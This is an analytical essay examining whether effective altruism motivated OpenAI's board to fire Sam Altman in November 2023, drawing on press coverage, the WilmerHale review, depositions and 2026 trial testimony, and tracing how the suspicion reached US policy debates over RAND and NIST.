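As the story spread, reports tended to count more effective altruists on the board. Roberts had counted at least two. Around 21 November, the news site Semafor counted three directors with "deep ties" to the movement, adding D'Angelo to Toner and McCauley. In *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, published in the online magazine Spiked on 26 November, Orlowski (2023) wrote that the board "consists of EA enthusiasts" and that OpenAI "was founded on the principles of EA". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the company's history, since Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat came more than a year after OpenAI's founding.

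Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* grouped "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and effective altruists together as a "bizarre class of people". It conceded, however, that the groups did not completely overlap and that not every director fitted the labels.

### Doomers against accelerationists

Most newspapers were more restrained than Khosla or the Daily Beast, and more often presented the firing as a battle between two camps. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023), published by the Washington Post on 18 November, reported that some employees saw Altman's commercial ambitions as a betrayal of OpenAI's mission. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* described the camps as "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, and "boomers", who played down the danger. The doomers wanted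 stricter regulation, and which side won could affect whether it came, so readers could now see a dispute between a chief executive and his directors as a contest over AI law.

On 24 November, a Wall Street Journal article by McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) described effective altruism as a source of division among employees and executives at several AI companies. By 12 December, when Robison (2023) wrote in Fortune about Khosla's dismissal of existential risk from AI, it had become normal to introduce the subject in terms of two camps, "doomers" and effective accelerationists.

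People in AI did disagree about how dangerous the technology was and how fast to build it, but the division into doomers and accelerationists fitted the people at the centre of the crisis badly. Altman had signed the statement on extinction risk in May, but Lichtenberg and Ivanova placed him in the accelerationist camp because he was excited about AI and compared it to the computer in *Star Trek*. They named Elon Musk as the foremost doomer, though he had launched his own AI company that year. A director who was happy for OpenAI to grow quickly but wanted its chief executive to tell the board the truth did not clearly belong in either camp.

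*Microsoft Scores Temporary Coup at OpenAI* (2023), an article in the student newspaper The Gazelle, called the story of "accelerationism vs. altruism" misguided. It then said that many of the directors were effective altruists and that debates over safety had probably contributed to the crisis. Its author evidently distrusted the popular story but had little other explanation for the firing.

### Why people believed it

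The board's silence greatly helped the explanation spread. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said in public. On the Friday call they told about 15 executives that Altman had lied to the board, but said legal reasons prevented them from elaborating. When Nadella asked D'Angelo whether there had been anything nefarious, D'Angelo answered "No" and spoke only in generalities. People had almost no account of what had led to such a drastic decision, so they looked at who the directors were.

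Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism were real and easy to look up. The Daily Beast reported that McCauley sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and that she and Toner were both board members of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

OpenAI had made these ties look worse by denying them. Shortly before the firing, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists". After the firing, reporters quickly showed that this was misleading, and readers could reasonably suspect that someone had been hiding something. But the spokesperson worked for the company that Altman ran, so the denial is poor evidence that the directors were hiding their own motives.

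A remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission also seemed to confirm the worst about the directors. The staff letter had attributed it to them as a group, but The New York Times reported that Toner, the director with the best-documented ties to effective altruism, had said it in reply to a protest from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

The explanation was easy to tell because Sam Bankman-Fried's recent conviction for fraud at FTX had given people a familiar story, in which clever people with grand moral theories wrecked a valuable company.

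The comparison is weak. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, a newsletter article written just after Altman's return, pointed out that the two cases were nearly opposite. In April 2018, early employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, tried to force him out because of his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. Many of them were effective altruists. They lacked the power to remove him, so they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism about him, but he stayed on the board of its US branch until 2019. OpenAI's directors, in contrast, had the power to remove a chief executive they distrusted and used it.

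Investors in OpenAI, like the employees who hoped to sell their shares, had a lot of money at stake. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a Forbes report that a group of investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. If the directors were ideologues, these investors did not need to ask whether Altman had misled the board, a question that could have lowered the value of their shares even if he returned.

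Financial interest does not explain everything. Roberts and Orlowski were journalists with no evident stake in the company, while the hedge fund Third Point, a large Microsoft shareholder, accused OpenAI's board of "stunningly poor governance" without blaming effective altruism.

### The campaign from Altman's house

Altman's allies had a further reason to discredit the board because they wanted him reinstated. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, contacted Altman soon after the firing. Altman considered starting a new company, but Chesky and Conway urged him to fight. On Saturday more than two dozen supporters gathered at Altman's house in San Francisco and lobbied the board to bring him back. The New York Times reconstructed these events from interviews with more than 25 people.

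Some of the campaign took place in public. Altman posted that he loved OpenAI's employees, and Murati and dozens of others replied with coloured hearts. Platformer called his posts "cleverly coordinated with his many allies at the company" and said they made him look like a deposed elected official about to sweep back into power.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Altman had enlisted Chris Lehane, a political consultant who had worked in the Clinton White House. It also reported that Lehane encouraged Altman to use social media and that Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. The first public sign of Lehane's role was Reuters' *Political veteran Chris Lehane nearing deal to join OpeanAI, The Information reports* (2024), which said that he had been advising Altman for more than a year, including on the ouster. *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’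 VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that Altman credited Chesky and Conway with helping him through the crisis and stopping him from making several mistakes.

There is good evidence that Altman's allies ran a press effort against the directors, but no comparable evidence that they invented the effective-altruism explanation or that Chesky's material mentioned the movement. Lehane had worked for both Armstrong and Chesky (Albergotti, 2024, *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election*), but a shared consultant doesn't show that anyone asked Armstrong to write his post. He may simply have been angry, like many other executives that weekend.

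The timing also suggests that the explanation did not need a campaign to start. The Information reported the split over safety on Friday evening, before the supporters gathered at Altman's house, and the two directors' affiliations were already public. The campaign probably helped the explanation spread by making people more sympathetic to Altman and more hostile to the board.

The private messages Altman's allies sent in December suggest that they were mainly worried about his reputation. Conway texted Altman to ask if he had a "plan B" to stop speculation about why the board had fired him. Altman replied that the new directors "really want silence" but that he thought it important to address the matter soon.

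### Writers who disagreed

Some writers thought the directors had handled the firing terribly but still had good reason to worry. Platformer listed Altman's other projects, including an eyeball-scanning cryptocurrency venture, a new investment fund and a plan to raise billions of dollars for a company making AI chips. It was unclear what he had told the board about the chip company, which might speed up AI development considerably while he was also running a nonprofit project meant to develop AI with care. On this view, directors with no interest in effective altruism could have had serious questions for him.

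Platformer concluded that the board "got almost everything wrong, but they were right to worry". It also predicted some of the damage, saying that the crisis had made people who worked on AI safety look like "laughingstocks" and that social media was dividing the debate into "warring fandoms".

Others blamed money. Scientific American's opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that very rich people had defeated a nonprofit because they disliked its personnel decision. This reasonably described how Altman got his job back but, as the article acknowledged, could not explain why he had lost it. The article also called the outcome a victory for effective accelerationists, so it kept the story of two opposing camps and changed only which one deserved sympathy. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* was more sceptical and treated both camps'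 philosophies as a thin cover for Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

Effective altruism also had defenders, the best known of whom was the blogger Scott Alexander. His essay *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), which was circulating on the movement's online forum by 29 November, pointed to the good the movement had done. A forum user named elifland replied that it had done some really good things, but did not think Alexander had shown that its overall effect was positive. Elifland noted that many of its leading members gave priority to AI and other catastrophic risks, so a defence of the movement had to cover that work as well. Whether effective altruism had been good for the world was a separate question from whether it had anything to do with Altman's firing.

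### What a director's affiliation shows

Obsolete looked more closely than most at the claim that the board members were effective altruists. It found Toner's name 87 times on the effective altruism forum, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all. None of the long-standing effective altruists asked about him thought he was one. Semafor's evidence for D'Angelo's "deep ties" was mostly his business connections with Moskovitz.

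Those who counted Sutskever among the effective altruists pointed to his fear of a superintelligent AI. Roberts and the Daily Beast both cited a report in The Atlantic that he had once burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that did not share human goals. This is evidence that he worried about safety, and it is relevant to whether safety played a part in his vote, but it doesn't connect him to effective altruism. As Obsolete observed, Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking also worried about superintelligent machines.

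Toner's and McCauley's affiliation with effective altruism makes it more likely that they took the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously, and perhaps that they would accept a large financial loss to reduce it. Anyone trying to guess their motives in November 2023 was still right to consider it. But every director was supposed to have these priorities under OpenAI's charter. If a director put the mission ahead of investors' money, observers could not tell from her behaviour alone whether she was following the movement's ideas or the company's own rules.

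Affiliation also can't explain why the board removed Altman in November 2023 rather than earlier. Toner and McCauley had been directors for years, and their ties to the movement were no secret. The board's shrinking may partly explain the timing, but they still needed Sutskever and D'Angelo to remove him. Obsolete asked, a little mockingly, whether two effective altruists were supposed to have infected the other two, who had both co-founded multibillion-dollar companies.

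The directors' choice of successors is mixed evidence for the effective-altruism explanation. Shear's views on slowing AI development fit it, but the directors first chose Murati, who was trying to rehire Altman within two days. If they had wanted to take control of OpenAI for a movement, they would presumably have checked whether their new chief executive supported them.

A more modest version of the theory is that the movement's insularity led the directors to handle Altman's firing badly. Semafor took roughly this view, writing that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". This version is more plausible, since the directors plainly misjudged how staff and investors would react. But Sutskever and D'Angelo made the same mistake despite long experience in technology companies, and the directors acted in secret partly because they feared Altman's network,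 a fear that had little to do with philosophy.

These arguments show that the facts available in 2023 supported the effective-altruism explanation much less strongly than Khosla or the Daily Beast supposed, though they do not rule it out. Even if Toner and McCauley had acted out of concern for the movement's goals, that would not have answered the board's original complaint, because they could still have been right that Altman had misled them. In 2026 Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune reported.

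## What investigations and sworn testimony later showed about the board's reasons

People who argued about the firing in 2023 often failed to distinguish between the directors' possible reasons. The directors might have feared that Altman was making AI more dangerous (a safety motive), wanted to advance effective altruism or organisations close to it (a movement motive), or simply stopped believing what he told them. These reasons can overlap, since a director who fears an AI catastrophe has more cause than most to want an honest chief executive. But the effective-altruism explanation is true only if the directors had a movement motive. The evidence came out over more than two years.

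### March 2024: the law firm's review

The settlement that brought Altman back provided for an independent investigation. A special committee of the two new directors, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

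According to the summary, the directors' decision followed from a breakdown in their relationship with Altman and a loss of trust. It "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November had "accurately recounted" the board's reasons. If so, the directors' complaint about Altman's candour was sincere, and the Daily Beast had been wrong to treat it as a pretext.

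In its review, WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning the people most affected, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Very little that a chief executive does would oblige a board to fire him, so the finding leaves open whether a sensible board could have chosen to fire Altman.

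Taylor told reporters that there had been "a significant breakdown in trust" and that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) pointed out that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The summary gave no examples of what Altman had told the directors and did not say whether any of it was false. The New Yorker reported two years later that WilmerHale had briefed the committee orally and had never produced a written report, so outsiders had no fuller document to consult.

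OpenAI had an obvious interest in ruling out product safety as a reason for Altman's firing, because that would have worried customers and regulators. It had no similar interest in protecting the former directors. A finding that they had acted for an outside movement would have suited Altman's supporters, but the summary contains no such finding.

The board then reinstated Altman as a director. Taylor said it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The board still included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman. Altman conceded that he should have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care". Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) printed a joint statement by Toner and McCauley, who said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight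 should be unacceptable".

### May 2024: Toner gives examples

Toner finally gave a detailed public account in late May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said the board was not told in advance about the release of ChatGPT and learned of it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. According to Toner, he had also given them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

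Toner also said that two executives had told the directors about their experiences with Altman in October 2023. They used the phrase "psychological abuse", said he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI, and supported their complaints with screenshots. In an article for The Economist the same week, she and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had complained to them of a "toxic culture of lying".

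These examples are not equally serious. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become famous, so failing to tell the board may have been careless rather than deceitful. The company said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had not profited from it. False statements about safety processes are harder to excuse, because the directors needed to know how OpenAI checked its models to do their job. This was the only item on her list directly about safety, and her complaint was that Altman had misinformed the board about it.

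Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject, and pointed to WilmerHale's finding that safety had not been the cause of the firing. Her account didn't really contradict that finding, because a board can fire someone for giving it false information about safety without believing that any particular product is unsafe.

### The paper that praised Anthropic

Toner also said on the podcast that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The dispute began with "Decoding Intentions", a paper that she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published at CSET, her think tank, in October 2023.

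The paper is about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they promise about AI. Because promises are easy to make, it examines costly signals, which are statements or actions that would harm the sender if it failed to follow through. A company might, for instance, publish a commitment it would be embarrassed to break, or give up revenue by holding back a product. Much of the paper concerns military AI and government policy, and only part of it deals with companies.

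"Decoding Intentions" discussed the document OpenAI had published about the risks of GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The paper described the document as a real attempt to inform the public, but judged that the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it by setting off a race among competitors. Anthropic, in contrast, had delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. The paper interpreted the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have encouraged.

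The New York Times reported during the crisis that Altman had complained to Toner that the paper could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. She defended the paper as academic work. His complaint was understandable, since few companies would want a director praising a competitor in print. But according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified in 2026 that Altman then misrepresented her position to another director, as though she wanted Toner removed.

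"Decoding Intentions" gives the effective-altruism explanation some support, because it shows that a month before the firing Toner thought well of Anthropic, a company with close ties to the movement. But Sutskever, whose vote the board needed, disliked the paper. In 2025 he testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He also testified that he had at one point told Altman he supported removing Toner, so he can't have been following her lead at that stage.

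### Sutskever's dossier

Sutskever testified in a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable purpose. Lawyers for both sides questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and parts of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* were circulating online by early November.

Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the right response was to fire him. He sent the memo in a form of email that disappears after it is read, and he didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

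Other accounts put the dossier at about 70 pages, probably because they also count a separate memo criticising Brockman, which Sutskever wrote and sent to the directors. The 52-page figure covers only the memo about Altman.

Sutskever wrote the memo at the directors' request. He testified that the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who had heard his complaints and wanted to know if he had screenshots. D'Angelo had no known tie to effective altruism, and he seems to have asked for evidence before he acted.

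Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo accused Altman of lying to her about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, on a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. The issue was whether the model needed review by the company's Deployment Safety Board before release. Others described Altman playing executives against one another, for example by telling Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how he would run the company.

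The deposition also showed how little Sutskever had checked. He had not asked Kwon about the safety board, and in 2025 he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. He said that in hindsight he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed such a review, because his information was second-hand. The memo claimed that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Lightcap, and he never spoke to Lightcap. He had suggested several people for the directors to interview but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified, adding that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

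This seriously weakens the case that Altman lied, but it matters much less for explaining Sutskever's vote, because a false belief can still be a sincere motive. It also fits WilmerHale's finding that the directors acted without a full inquiry. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

By November 2023, Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but he had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Departures in early 2023 created that majority, which largely explains why the board did not act sooner. Sutskever said he had not talked to either woman very often in 2023.

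### The proposed merger with Anthropic

Nearly two years after the firing, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about the movement, including the links from Toner through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky to Anthropic, where Karnofsky's wife Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario worked. Politico had described this network in October 2023. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy.

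Sutskever also testified that, on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact, though The Information had reported during the crisis that OpenAI's board approached Anthropic. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. The discussions went on "extremely briefly" and ended without an agreement.

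Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. None of the other directors opposed it. He said they were much more supportive than he was, and he recalled that Toner was the most supportive.

The proposal to merge with Anthropic fits the effective-altruism explanation better than any other evidence, since directors who removed Altman to hand OpenAI to the movement's friends would be expected to make such an offer the next day. But the board had first chosen Murati, not Dario Amodei, to run the company, and Sutskever testified that the proposal came after the firing. By then OpenAI's executives were warning that the company might collapse, and merging with a competitor that could run it was one way to save it. OpenAI's charter also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help.

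The merger proposal is therefore better evidence of what Toner would accept in an emergency than of why four directors had voted to remove Altman. Chelsea_Sun (2025) wrote in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* that the board had "seriously discussed" the merger, a stronger claim than Sutskever's account supports, but still concluded that "the crisis wasn't ideology".

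Sutskever's attitude to Anthropic also suggests that he had no part in any such plan. While Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, he wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. In his memo, Sutskever blamed Altman for not giving Amodei a clear answer. He thought Altman should have turned Amodei down outright.

Eddy also asked Sutskever about Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered her saying it "even more directly than that". He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but at that moment his own answer was "definitely 'No'".

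### April 2026: the New Yorker's investigation

In April 2026 the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They had spoken to more than a hundred people connected to him and obtained Sutskever's memos. For years, many people in Silicon Valley had asked, "What did Ilya see?" and assumed that the memos must reveal a single terrible act.

In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz described "a small accumulation" of behaviour, rather than a single act, that had persuaded people like Sutskever that they could not trust Altman with such an important technology. Some examples were trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table-tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke. Other examples were serious, including the allegation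 that he had misled directors and executives about which safety tests a product needed.

The two journalists spent months looking into lurid rumours about Altman's private life, which his rivals were promoting, and found nothing to support them. Farrow also said that Altman's critics ranged from people who feared that AI would kill everyone to people who thought that even a company that cared only about profit should not have a chief executive who kept making conflicting statements. People could therefore distrust Altman without fearing extinction or belonging to effective altruism.

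For Sutskever, however, safety and trust were closely connected. The New Yorker quoted him as saying he did not think Altman should be the one with "his finger on the button". According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors took the memos as proof that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted". By this reasoning, AI risk played a part in the decision because it was why dishonesty mattered so much. WilmerHale's summary had left out this connection by separating safety concerns from the loss of trust.

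### May 2026: the trial

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. His lawyers had an incentive to present Altman as dishonest, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that they used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The jury therefore heard mostly the unflattering parts of a complicated history. But these witnesses had made similar complaints before Musk sued, and they now made them under oath.

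Murati's testimony was the most important new evidence, because so much of Sutskever's memo relied on her. She said that by the autumn of 2023 Altman was "not always" candid with her. She testified that he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked if she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered, "no". Dupré (2026) reported the exchange in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Her account partly fills a gap in the memo, because she had taken part in the conversation, while Sutskever had only heard about it.

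Murati also testified that Altman was "creating chaos" by telling different people opposite things. Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her position shows that someone could share the board's complaints and still think that firing Altman was a mistake. It also makes her an unlikely ally of anyone trying to take over the company.

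Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, backed up part of Toner's podcast account. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis was hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but she had no documented link to effective altruism.

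*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner, testifying by video, traced the start of the board's decision to when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns. She also had views on safety. Lopatto's (2026) courtroom notes record her saying that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

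In video testimony also used at the trial, McCauley said that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She described a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, and said that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". McCauley had one of the clearest links to effective altruism, and her testimony is probably the best evidence of a safety motive from any of the four directors. However, she raised safety as a reason for wanting reliable information, and the report of her testimony does not mention slowing OpenAI down.

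Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May and confirmed that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, he had given a slightly different account, saying that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and prepared the memo when directors asked for it. A Reuters story carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE also reported his view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

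Sutskever had a lot to lose by criticising Altman. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he and Murati had each founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI, which gave them a reason to criticise him. These conflicting interests do not seem to explain their testimony.

Altman denied being dishonest. Quartz (2026) reported that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was "completely trustworthy", Altman first replied "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little explanation beyond saying he had not been forthcoming with them. Even by his account, the reason they gave fits a loss of trust better than a dispute over safety.

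Musk's lawyers hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert witness. Answering a hypothetical question, he said that a nonprofit board should not tolerate a chief executive who released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. His answer went further than the evidence allowed because he assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts, and his opinion does not establish them.

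The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed the charity Musk had helped to fund. The jury was not asked to decide why the board had fired Altman or whether he had misled it, so the verdict neither clears him of dishonesty nor vindicates the directors. Jurors could have believed all of Toner's and McCauley's testimony and still rejected Musk's claims.

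### Was the effective-altruism explanation true?

Effective altruism probably did not drive Altman's firing, at least not in the way Khosla and the Daily Beast claimed. The complaints about Altman started with Sutskever and Murati, who had no documented ties to the movement. Sutskever had considered acting long before he approached Toner, and he rejected a merger with Anthropic. D'Angelo, the fourth vote, apparently asked for documentary evidence of Altman's dishonesty. Any version of the explanation requires these people to have been dupes or secret allies of Toner and McCauley, but the testimony suggests that two insiders brought their complaints to the outside directors.

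The lawsuit would also probably have exposed some trace of a plan by the directors to act on the movement's behalf, because OpenAI's lawyers had an incentive to discredit them, could question witnesses under oath and clearly knew about the connections between Toner, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. None of the testimony reported from the case describes the directors agreeing to such a plan, or consulting Open Philanthropy or Anthropic before the firing.

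A safety motive has much better support. The directors cared whether Altman told the truth about safety reviews because they expected the technology to become far more dangerous. Sutskever held this view as strongly as anyone. The board had not discovered a frightening new model, and it was not trying to slow OpenAI down, as people supposed in November 2023. WilmerHale, Shear and Toner all denied versions of that story. Each had only partial knowledge or some interest in the matter, but no later evidence has contradicted them.

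Loss of trust is the reason that recurs in every account, from the announcement on the day of the firing to the testimony given two and a half years later. The directors' consistency is good evidence that they believed Altman had deceived them, but it doesn't prove that he had. Some of their evidence was second-hand, they did not give him a chance to respond, and he still disputes it.

Effective altruism may still have made some difference. Toner's remark about destroying OpenAI and her support for the merger suggest that she was unusually willing to put the company at risk, which her years in the movement may partly explain. Nobody can say how she and McCauley would have voted without that background. Sutskever, who did not share it, decided before either of them that Altman should be removed.

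## How the suspicion reached policymakers, late 2023 to mid-2024

People in Washington began to argue about effective altruism's influence on the government in December 2023, when almost none of the testimony about the board's motives existed yet. They drew on sources such as grant records, staff lists and the names of people who had helped write President Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

### RAND and President Biden's order

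Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, less than three weeks before the firing. In Section 4, he directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, to develop guidance on AI safety. Companies building the most powerful models would also have to tell the government how they were training them, how they protected the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and what their safety tests had found. They did not need permission to release a model, which made the order more moderate than the licensing Altman himself had asked Congress for.

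In mid-December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. Jeff Alstott, the RAND researcher whose confidential licensing proposal had featured in Politico's October article, and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for the order's fourth section. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond a "technical assistance operation" and become an "influence operation". The researcher objected that RAND had recommended key provisions itself when it should have been helping officials carry out their own priorities. The conservative site Liberty Nation repeated the "influence operation" remark.

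There is good evidence that RAND took part. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that Matheny had openly said so days before Biden signed the order. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. He meant this as an accusation, but it also shows that RAND had presented its main ideas at a public hearing six weeks before the signing.

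The evidence that effective altruist money shaped the order is much weaker. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he used it for a policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a second gift of $10.5 million on similar terms and dates it to October 2023, though Politico had reported the combined sum by 13 October. Gifts with so few conditions don't show that Open Philanthropy dictated a reporting rule, though it presumably expected to approve of how Matheny spent the money.

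Matheny's role at Anthropic was a more direct conflict. He was one of five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors, and Anthropic was one of the companies the order would affect. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, as VentureBeat noted in December, and Matheny's term was due to end that month.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND does research and shares it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, told VentureBeat that Politico had written in a "conspiratorial tone" about something RAND had done for decades: "It is literally what we do." He said that he and his centre had not known about the order, and that its provisions on protecting model weights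 came from voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House months before his report on the subject.

Both articles brought up the OpenAI crisis. VentureBeat introduced effective altruism partly through Altman's firing and wrote that all the directors from outside the company "had EA connections", which is an overstatement in D'Angelo's case. DailyAI went straight from RAND to a passage on OpenAI's "internal struggle". Both used the crisis to explain who effective altruists were and why they might matter, not as evidence about the order. Liberty Nation used Sam Bankman-Fried for the same purpose, and seems to have mistaken RAND for a technology company.

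Cruz's letter of September 2024 went much further. He called the order an "audacious plan for the government to control AI development" and connected it with what he described as the Biden administration's censorship of social media. He was making the hidden-agenda charge, that a modest proposal is a cover for controlling AI as a whole, against a rule that mostly required companies to file reports.

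As proof that RAND was close to established AI companies, Cruz also pointed out that Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct and "effective altruism advocate", had left OpenAI's board the previous November. McCauley was one of the directors who had fired Altman, yet ten months after the crisis Cruz cited her as a sign that effective altruists and OpenAI were on the same side, much as critics had assumed before the firing.

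None of this changed the order while Biden was in office. Donald Trump rescinded it soon after returning to the presidency in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

### The House committee's letter to NIST

In November 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models and develop standards for them. The institute could give grants to outside researchers. On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, asking how the institute would choose grant recipients.

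The House lawmakers worried mainly about scientific quality. They wrote that findings in AI safety research "are often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism by outside experts, and that researchers in the field disagreed even about its scope and definitions. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), they wanted to avoid paying for research that used invalid tests or that companies kept secret, and they asked for a staff briefing. The article mentions neither effective altruism nor OpenAI.

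As other outlets retold the story, a complaint about how NIST awards grants became a complaint about the effective altruism movement. Politico reported that the committee had "chastised" NIST for failing to announce a competitive process. VentureBeat wrote that the members were particularly concerned about a planned research partnership with RAND, which it described as tied to technology billionaires and the "controversial" effective altruism movement. DailyAI headlined its story *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

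The two complaints overlap. If a small group of researchers mostly cite one another and one foundation pays many of them, outsiders have good reason to ask who checks the work. But the remedy the members proposed was open competition judged on scientific merit, and a researcher with ties to effective altruism could still win a grant that way.

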